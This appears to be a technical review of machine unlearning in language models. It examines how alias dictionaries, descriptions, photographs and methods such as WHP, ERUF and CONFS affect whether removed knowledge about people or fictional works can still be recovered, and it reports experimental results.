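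| People | GPT-5.4, with | Without | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with | Without | Qwen3-8B, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 97.6 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Technology, lesser-known | 89.1 | 76.6 | 91.6 | 80.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Tennis, popular | 93.4 | 87.3 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 47.8 |
| Tennis, lesser-known | 85.1 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Acting, popular | 96.8 | 95.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |
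| Acting, lesser-known | 77.6 | 56.9 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 40.3 | 41.0 |

The largest drop for GPT-5.4 was 20.6 points, for lesser-known actors. Raw scores understate the difference because they include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among four options for the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, GPT-5.4 knew about 70% of the answers for lesser-known actors when given the name and about 43% without it. For popular actors, the share fell only from about 96% to 94%. GPT-5.4 answers 98.5% of the questions about popular actors without the name, so Maharjan and Liu go too far when they call the name a "mandatory" trigger.

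Descriptions therefore work best for the targets that are hardest to remove. Harry Potter is far more famous than most people who might ask a company to delete their data. A little-known person is harder to identify by description, although 43% is still a lot of recovered knowledge.

The extra step helps to explain the drop. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to name invented people from written descriptions and to give each person's favourite number from their name. It learned both tasks almost perfectly, but when given a description and asked for the number, it was right only 11% of the time. Their model had to answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing can first produce the name and then use it, as Qwen3 did with Musk.

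The official name does not always get the most accurate answer from a model. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B called José García Castro a baseball player but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. A developer who listed only the official name would have missed the name that produced the correct answer.

### Erasing a musician's internal trace

Instead of listing the ways to refer to someone, a developer could try to weaken whatever they all activate inside the model. In January 2026, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, proposed a method for this called ERUF. It has three stages:

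1. Ask the model many questions about a target and about other subjects, and record its activations. The average for the target minus the average for the others gives a direction, $d = \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{pos}}) - \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{neg}})$, which serves as the target's signature.
2. Add a small component to the network that weakens the part of the activations along this direction and leaves the rest alone.
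3. Train the model to prefer the answers it gives with the component in place, so that the change remains after its removal.

The second stage depends on how strongly the current text activates the signature. If the activations lie $z$ standard deviations above normal in that direction, the component acts with strength

$$g = \sigma\big(1.6\,(z - 3)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the linear probes. The strength is about 4% at $z = 1$, 50% at $z = 3$ and 96% at $z = 5$. Text about something else should therefore pass through almost unchanged. This stage doesn't require the text to contain a name, so a description that strongly activates the signature should trigger it too.

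ERUF still uses a short list of up to 12 tokens from the target's name, which the training penalises in the third stage. When Mahmood and colleagues left out this penalty, the name appeared in 3.3% of answers instead of none. The model also gave words associated with the target a higher probability than before unlearning, whereas the full method reduced that probability to about 7% of its original level.

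They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 11 musical acts, including Taylor Swift and the Indian singer Arijit Singh. They counted an answer as a recovery if it named the target, if it contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave the target's tokens an average probability of at least 2%. The table shows the recovery rate and, as a stricter measure, the share of answers that named the target.

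| Prompt | Recovery, original | Recovery, ERUF | Named, original | Named, ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual name | 77.1% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 1.4% |
| Alias only | 88.9% | 22.5% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Description only | 69.7% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| Masked name | 40.0% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% |

A masked-name prompt replaces the name with a placeholder, for instance in a sentence about a pop singer with re-recorded albums. The method reduced recovery for all four kinds of prompt, so its effect extends beyond the usual name. But after unlearning, the model named the target more often when given a description than when asked a question containing the name, although the original model did the opposite.

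Mahmood and colleagues also ran a separate audit using prompts that left out the target's usual names. After unlearning, the share of answers that named the target fell from 31.1% to 7.0%. Four other unlearning methods left it between 15.2% and 35.3%, and two of them barely reduced it or made it worse.

Some of these scores are hard to interpret. One of the alias prompts uses "T. Swift", which contains most of the name, so an answer could count as naming her just by repeating it. One description prompt, about a South Asian vocalist known for romantic Bollywood songs, requires only the matching category of music, which a model could supply without knowing of Singh. The naming results for descriptions are more convincing, since the model had to produce the name itself.

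ERUF can also suppress information about other musicians whom the model should remember. A model that had become reluctant to discuss pop music in general would do well on these tests, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the targets. Results also varied between models. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ERUF kept the name out of nearly all answers but made the associated words about 11 times as probable. Mahmood and colleagues present the method as weakening a target's internal representation and don't claim that it deletes the representation.

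### The same question with a photograph

Users can also leave out the name by showing a picture to a model that accepts images. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary vision-language models recalled about half as many facts when they had to rely on a picture of the subject instead of its name. A picture, like a description, is therefore usually less effective than a name at eliciting facts.

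Liu, Chen and colleagues removed most of that difference before testing unlearning in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (August 2026). Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, contains 250 targets, including people, landmarks and films, that two families of models recognised from both the name and the picture. Each of its roughly 12,000 test questions comes in two versions. One might ask where Taylor Swift was born, while the other shows her picture and asks where the person in the image was born.

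The unlearning data also came in two versions, one with the target's name and one with a picture in its place. The test used different pictures from the training, so a model couldn't pass by forgetting a particular image. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried gradient ascent, NPO, training on refusals, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer a false answer to the true one. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after unlearning that updated all its weights.

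| Method | Names in training, names in test | Names in training, pictures in test | Pictures in training, pictures in test | Pictures in training, names in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Training on refusals | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

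Training with names had much less effect on questions with pictures than on questions with names. In relative terms, NPO lowered accuracy by 41% when the test used names and by 14% when it used pictures, so about a third of the effect carried over. For the other methods, the share was between 27% and 32%. When training used pictures, about 60% of the effect carried over to names. After NPO training with names, the model said it didn't know where Taylor Swift was born but correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her picture.

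Even a third may be too high. The benchmark also tests related subjects that the model should remember. After name-based training with NPO, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the targets and by 11.9 points for these other subjects. The two drops were also close for DPO and for training on refusals, and gradient ascent lowered accuracy more for the other subjects than for the targets. The lower scores on pictures may therefore reflect general damage to the model instead of forgetting that spread from the name. But the other subjects are related to the targets, so some forgetting could have spread to them too, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

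Rewording a question made much less difference than replacing the name with a picture. When both training and test questions used names, accuracy after NPO was 55.6% on reworded questions and 49.8% on the original wording. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, name-based NPO, this time with LoRA, also reduced accuracy more on named questions (from 88.0% to 66.5%) than on pictures (from 85.9% to 78.8%).

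None of these four methods replaces names. Wen and colleagues came closer in an experiment with 100 invented people. They first trained Gemma 3 4B to name each person from either photographs or written descriptions, then tried to make it forget by training it on a different name for each person. When the new names came with the same kind of input as the original ones, the model lost the old names about equally for photographs and descriptions. But when it had learned from photographs and the new names came with descriptions, it could still give the original names of most of the people it had recognised in photographs.

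The experiment tested only names, not facts about the people, and it gave each person a specific new name, whereas WHP would use a generic prediction. The result still suggests that a text-only method could leave a model able to recognise someone whose face it had learned from pictures.

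## Whether a list of aliases can be complete

A developer could respond to leaks like these by adding more terms to the dictionary. Whether it could ever be complete depends on what it has to contain, and there are at least three possible standards:

- every name in a given text, such as the seven Harry Potter novels
- every expression that could lead the model to the target, including descriptions nobody has thought of yet
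- enough terms for forgetting to spread to the rest

Listing every name in a text is possible, though laborious, but no list can include every possible expression. WHP may not need a complete list of either if forgetting spreads far enough to terms that aren't listed, which only experiments can show.

### What a missing term does to the training labels

WHP takes its labels from the baseline model's predictions on the translated text, after a correction from the reinforced model. Suppose the dictionary contains "Harry" but not "Muggles". The sentence "Harry told the Muggles that he was studying" then becomes "Jon told the Muggles that he was studying". The baseline model can still recognise the books from "Muggles", so it may still predict "magic". With invented logits and $\alpha = 5$, the calculation might go like this:

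| Next token | Baseline model on translated text | Reinforced model on original text | Generic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 5.0 |
| law | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 − 5 × 0 = 3.0 |

The label is "magic", so fine-tuning trains the model to continue a sentence about Harry with a word from the books. The model would probably have predicted "magic" anyway, so this step at best leaves the link between Harry and magic unchanged and may strengthen it.

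The reinforced model would have caught the problem if it had given "magic" a higher logit. "Magic" leads "law" by 3.0 on the translated text, and the formula multiplies the difference between the two models by 5, so the difference has to exceed 0.6. In general, if the rival word's logit does not rise, the correction works when

$$v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}} > \frac{\text{lead on the translated text}}{\alpha}$$

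A large difference can arise in two ways. The extra training may have taught the reinforced model something the baseline model barely knew, such as the name of a minor shopkeeper. Or the original passage may contain other names that WHP did replace, such as "Hogwarts", and restoring them makes "magic" much more likely.

The correction fails when the missing term is so well known that it identifies the books by itself. The baseline model is then already confident, so neither the extra training nor the other names add much. Eldan and Russinovich ran into this weakness when they used the reinforced model without a dictionary. Omitting "You-Know-Who" is therefore much worse than omitting the shopkeeper, although GPT-4 is also less likely to overlook it. Raising $\alpha$ above 15 would remove "magic" in this example, but it would also penalise ordinary words whose logits happened to rise a little.

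An unlisted term can also become a training label. Once a passage has mentioned Muggles, the baseline model will often predict the word again, as it would any unusual word. WHP leaves later appearances of a listed term out of the loss, but it can't do this for a term missing from its list, so it trains the model to write "Muggles". The repetition alone does little harm, since any model can repeat a word from earlier in the passage.

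Whether a label leaks depends mostly on whether the dictionary covers the words before it. The dictionary changes the text that the baseline model receives, but the model can still predict a listed name. If the unlisted word "Muggle-born" makes the model likely to predict "Hermione", that name can become the label even though it is in the dictionary. If "Hermione" comes first, a generic name replaces it, and the model is then unlikely to predict "Muggle-born".

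### Every name in one text

The novels contain a finite number of words, so someone could in principle list every name in them, but they would first have to decide what counts as a name. The *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), a set of rules for marking names in novels, tells annotators to mark part of a name, such as "Harry", only if it identifies the character and the book uses it often. Annotators also mark misspelled names, such as "Theverar", which a character with a speech impediment says for "Severard" in Joe Abercrombie's *The Blade Itself*. In the Harry Potter novels, for example, the French student Fleur Delacour calls Harry "'Arry". A program that looks for exact matches would miss that spelling unless the list included it.

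The count also depends on whether variants of a name are counted separately. To and Le told their grader to treat "Dumbledore" and "Professor Dumbledore" as one entity but "Hogwarts" and "Hogwarts Express" as two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* merges "Lily Evans" with "Lily Potter", her married name, so its 1,862 entities have more than 1,862 names. Merging makes sense for a grader or a catalogue of characters, but WHP has to find the words themselves, so its dictionary needs the variants.

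Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages, and they don't report how much of the text these covered. If the passages covered a share $c$ of the novels and a term appears in $k$ unrelated places, the chance that GPT-4 never received it is

$$(1-c)^k$$

If the passages cover half of the text, a term that appears once has a 50% chance of being absent from all of them, and one that appears in five places has a 3% chance. The real risk is somewhat higher for repeated terms because their appearances tend to cluster in the same chapters. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the language model the whole text, which for the novels is about 4,100 blocks of 512 tokens.

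Reading passages with a language model is only one way to build the list:

| Method | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the text | invented words, full names, spells | ordinary words with a special meaning |
| Word-frequency analysis | terms and phrases that recur | terms that appear once or twice |
| Questions to the target model | names the model readily produces, including some from outside the text | names it recognises but does not bring up |

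Eldan and Russinovich suggested using frequency analysis to find distinctive terms. In its simplest form, this divides a phrase's frequency in the unlearn target by its frequency in ordinary text. If "the Dark Lord" occurred 300 times per million words in the novels and once per million elsewhere, it would score 300, so the method could find it even though each of its words is common. But the method can't tell a distinctive term that appears once from any other rare word, and it doesn't supply a generic translation. The ordinary text should also contain little about Harry Potter, or the most famous terms will score too low.

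The target model itself can also help to build a list. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, describe a method called CONFS that collects facts about a person in four steps:

1. Give the model only the person's name and ask it five times to recall everything about them.
2. Have GPT-4o split the answers into single facts, then ask the target model for further details, such as the year in which the person published a book.
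3. Turn each fact into a question and answer.
4. Ask each question five more times and discard the facts that the model does not consistently repeat.

Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on 20 fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark, using a model that had learned 400 questions and answers about them. The lists covered 38% of the answers. This figure is conservative because a single item had to match the whole answer. For an author born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, separate entries for "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh" did not count as a match. In more than half of the misses, the list contained at least part of the answer.

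The follow-up questions raised coverage only slightly, from 34.5% to 37.5%. The last step cut the lists from a total of 757 items to 300 without reducing coverage. An older method produced 4,000 items but covered only 16% of the answers, so the length of a list is a poor measure of its completeness.

CONFS collects facts instead of names, but a developer could ask a model for aliases in the same way. The list would then reflect what that particular model has learned. It could still miss some aliases, because a model may recognise a nickname in a prompt without mentioning it when asked for nicknames.

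*Making LLMs Truly Forget* reports a comparable gap. Its method looks for chains of facts that would let a model work out a forgotten fact about Harry Potter characters. Using only the entities in the model's answers, the search found a valid chain for 76% of the target facts on one of Google's Gemma models and 91% on a Qwen model. Adding entities decoded from the models' activations raised these figures to 93% and 96%, so the answers had left out relevant connections that were present inside the network.

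### Estimating what two lists have missed

Two lists made independently can be used to estimate how many terms both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in a second.

Suppose a language model finds 1,500 terms, frequency analysis finds 1,200, and 1,000 terms appear on both lists. The language model found 1,000 of the 1,200 terms on the other list, or five in six. If it also found five in six of all the terms, the total is

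$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1500 \times 1200}{1000} = 1800$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of terms they share. Together the lists contain 1,700 different terms, so about 100 others are probably missing from both.

With numbers this large, chance would typically move the estimate by only a dozen or so terms. A much bigger source of error is the assumption that the two methods find terms independently of each other. Both would easily find "Quidditch" and might miss an everyday word that has a special meaning in one scene. Suppose the novels contain another 400 terms that neither method can detect. The true total would then be 2,200, but the estimate would still be 1,800 because the lists and their overlap would be the same.

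The estimate is therefore too low when both methods tend to miss the same aliases. Two language models would be a poor choice, since they have learned from much of the same text and probably pick out similar terms as distinctive. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* used two models to extract its entities, but gave the second model the first one's results to review. That is a good way to find more entities, but the overlap between their results can't be used to estimate how many remain. If the methods instead specialise in different kinds of terms, the overlap is unusually small and the estimate can be too high.

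Even a list with every name in the novels would lack names that people use only elsewhere. The English novels never use the Cyrillic spelling of "Harry Potter", but it brought out knowledge in Russian. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build large databases of facts, describes how developers collect such names from Wikipedia. If a page called X redirects to page Y, or a link with the text X leads to page Y, they record X as an alias of Y. This method also captures translated names, because French pages link "Londres" to the English article on London. But it captures only names that people have used in a link or redirect.

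### Every expression that could lead to the target

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, give a definition of forgetting that covers every possible expression. They write a fact as a triplet $(s, r, o)$, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). For every prompt $x$ and every such fact about the target, they require that

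$$(s,r,o) \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; (s,r,o) \notin g\big(x + \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)$$

The function $g$ extracts the facts from a text, and $x + \mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is the prompt followed by the model's answer. The model must never complete a fact that the prompt did not contain. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", it has failed. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this for all prompts, and they test only whether the model can supply the name when given facts, or a fact when given the name.

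No finite list can include every description that identifies an entity, because someone can always construct another. The reference graph in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* contains 4,122 relations between entities in the novels, which can form about 8.5 million pairs. Many of these pairs describe nobody, but a writer can also combine three relations, or ten. Descriptions can contain other descriptions too, as in "the sister of the best friend of the boy with the scar".

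A user can create a new name in the prompt, for example by stating that "Bluebird" means the headmaster of Hogwarts and then asking how Bluebird died. Adding "Bluebird" to the dictionary would be useless, because the next user could choose a different word.

This argument shows that no list can contain every expression, but not that unlearning must fail, because an expression identifies the target only if the model can resolve it. "Bluebird" leads to Dumbledore through the words "headmaster of Hogwarts". If the model no longer connects those words with him, the new name won't lead to him either. The millions of possible descriptions all draw on a limited number of facts in the model. Breaking the link between a fact and the target weakens every description that uses the fact, including those nobody has written yet.

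It may still be hard to break enough links. Some facts, such as being an orphan, wearing glasses and having a scar, fit many people and identify the target only in combination. For this reason, Mahmood and colleagues included prompts that combine several weak clues. A model can rebuild other links by reasoning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. Some links may not involve the name at all, as *ShadowBench* suggested for lesser-known people.

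Some researchers therefore define the data to forget more narrowly. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) counts only the training texts that contain the target's name. The paper concedes that this may omit texts that refer to the target implicitly, but accepts the omission to keep the definition precise. A chapter that mentions Voldemort only as "You-Know-Who" would not count, so a model could keep what it had learned from that chapter and still meet the definition.

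### Enough terms for forgetting to spread

A developer doesn't need a complete list if training on the listed terms also removes what the model associates with unlisted ones. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), earlier work on forgetting whole entities shows that results depend heavily on the quality of the examples, and that many methods remove little beyond those examples. Recent experiments give conflicting results on how far forgetting spreads. They mostly use gradient ascent and test missing facts instead of missing names, so they are only indirect evidence about WHP.

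Kim and colleagues found that removing some facts about a person did not make the model forget other facts about the same person. They taught Llama 2 ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, along with facts about 180 others. They then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten facts and checked whether the model kept the other five. In a second run, they also tried to remove five facts per author that the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps.

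| Facts | Before | Known facts removed | Known and unknown facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, on the list | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, about the same authors, left off the list | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the probability of the omitted facts fell only slightly more than that of facts about authors unrelated to the request. Almost all of the drop was therefore general damage to the model. Without that comparison, it could easily have looked like forgetting that had spread to the omitted facts.

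Yamashita and colleagues got a much better result with incomplete lists. They had each model write facts and explanatory sentences about a real person, then applied gradient ascent to both. Across 30 people, the lists of facts covered only 38% of what Mistral 7B got right in the test and 43% of what Llama 3.1 8B got right, but both models stopped giving any correct answers about the targets. When the researchers prompted for specific types of fact, such as place of birth, coverage rose to almost 90%. Forgetting was again complete, and the models kept more of their other knowledge. Llama's accuracy on facts about other people was 86% with the fuller lists, compared with 70% with the shorter ones.

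The zero scores are less impressive than they look, because Yamashita and colleagues trained until the scores reached zero and then reported the results. Enough gradient ascent will make a model forget almost anything. The more useful finding is that getting the scores to zero caused more damage when the list was incomplete.

Their sentences also accounted for much of the effect. When they trained on the facts alone, Mistral could still name the person from a Wikipedia paragraph with the name masked in 80% of cases, and Llama in 55%. Training on the facts had taught the models to stop going from a name to an attribute, but this only partly carried over to going from an attribute to a name.

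The two studies also differ in how the models had learned the facts. Kim and colleagues added theirs in fine-tuning, as separate questions and answers about people who appear nowhere else. A model has probably seen a real person's birthplace and career together in many documents, so forgetting one might more easily spread to the other. Yamashita and colleagues also tried their method on invented authors whose details the models had learned only in fine-tuning, and forgetting was again complete. That result is only weak evidence against this explanation, because they again trained until the scores reached zero, and the models had learned the details from short passages that each combined several facts.

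*Making LLMs Truly Forget* provides evidence from Harry Potter itself. The experiment removed 100 facts about the characters, then tested the chains of other facts from which the model could work out the removed ones. A chain counted as broken if the model got any fact in it wrong, and earned partial credit if the model only became less confident. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before.

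| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 targets | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| The targets and selected supporting facts | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Removing the targets alone broke many chains while most nearby facts survived, so the forgetting appeared to spread along the chains. Some of this apparent spread may come from how the targets were selected, since the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, and one target could be part of another target's chain. The effect also depends on the training method. With LoRA, the first score for Qwen fell from 0.799 to 0.109.

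On Gemma, removing every supporting fact produced a perfect score by ruining the model, which scored zero on a reasoning test. The method in the middle row avoids this by removing the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest summed model confidence. On Qwen, this meant removing 236 facts instead of 616. A control that removed only the targets but used 236 training examples scored 0.871, so more training accounts for over half of the improvement from 0.799 to 0.926.

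### Names fade faster than ordinary words

Forgetting may also affect some kinds of words more than others. Yamashita and colleagues compared proper nouns, such as "Berlin", with common nouns, such as "historian". They applied one step of gradient ascent to each sentence about a person, then masked one word at a time and measured how much harder that word had become for the model to predict. They looked only at words that stated a fact about the person and appeared once in the sentence.

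| Model | Rise in loss, proper nouns | Rise in loss, common nouns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0093 | 0.0040 | 0.015 |

In both models, the loss rose more than twice as much for proper nouns. Similarly, the model in WHP lost "Dumbledore" much faster than "forehead".

Part of the difference may arise because gradient ascent has the strongest effect on words to which the model assigns low probability, and a model may assign a lower probability to a particular town than to a common occupation. Yamashita and colleagues don't report comparing nouns that were equally likely at the start. The result also covers only one training step, so it can't show whether common nouns would catch up with more training.

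If the pattern holds, it is a problem for anyone relying on a list of names, because the list covers the words that are easiest to forget, while descriptions consist largely of the words that take longest to forget.

WHP allows a more direct test of how many terms are enough. A developer could leave a random quarter of the dictionary out of training, then ask questions that contain only the omitted terms. If the model leaks no more often on these than on questions with the listed terms, forgetting has spread to the omitted terms and the list is long enough. Repeating the test with half and then three quarters of the terms omitted would show when forgetting stops spreading. The questions should be ones the original model answers correctly, and the test should include questions about other fantasy novels to detect general damage. Nobody seems to have done this, although it would take only a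 few more runs of about an hour each on a single processor.

### The cost of a longer list

Adding every doubtful term to the dictionary could do harm, because many terms also have uses outside the target. To and Le count "wand", "potion" and "spell" as generic, and a dictionary that left them out would keep much of the novels' atmosphere in the translated text. But if the dictionary replaced "wand" with "stick", WHP would train the model to continue passages about wands as though they were about sticks. The model might then do worse on a story about a fairy godmother's wand. WHP's lower scores on English mythology may reflect this kind of damage.

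"Ron", by contrast, nearly always means Ron Weasley within the novels, so replacing it there causes little confusion. But the model may also change what it predicts about other people called Ron. Every training passage comes from Harry Potter material, so the model may learn to make the change only in that context, but nobody has measured this.

Building the list automatically can make the problem worse. *Machine Knowledge* notes that a list built from Wikipedia links would include "Apple" as an alias of Apple Inc. Using that list to make a model forget the company could also affect what the model knows about fruit.

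Including facts in the list that the model never learned is harmful too, at least with gradient ascent. In Kim and colleagues' second run, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 when the list contained only known facts. There was no specific knowledge to remove, so the training mostly disturbed everything else. WHP should suffer less, because replacing a name the baseline model doesn't recognise with another unfamiliar name will hardly change the predictions.

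In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a copy of itself that is instructed to say it doesn't know. If the answer so far contains word pieces from the forgotten name, the copy tends to complete the name, which would teach it to the model again. They therefore keep a list of the target's aliases and delete those tokens from the copy's predictions. An alias missing from the list would not be deleted, much as "Muggles" is not replaced in WHP.

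Chen and colleagues always delete the first token of an alias, but they delete later tokens only when the earlier ones have just appeared, to avoid blocking unrelated words. Llama 2's first token for "Dumbledore" is "D", so with that model the rule would also block any other word that begins with that token. The damage should be limited because the rule applies only when the model is answering questions about the target, but it would grow with each alias on the list.

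Marking individual words in the text might work better than listing words to replace everywhere. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates tokens that carry the unwanted information from those that any sentence needs, and reports that training with correct labels removes more of that information while preserving more of the rest. With such labels, a developer could treat "wand" as distinctive in one sentence and ordinary in the next. The paper describes correct labels as unavailable or very costly in practice, so it trains a model to estimate them. Coreference software could supply some of the labels for names, but not for a word like "wand", which doesn't refer to any particular character.
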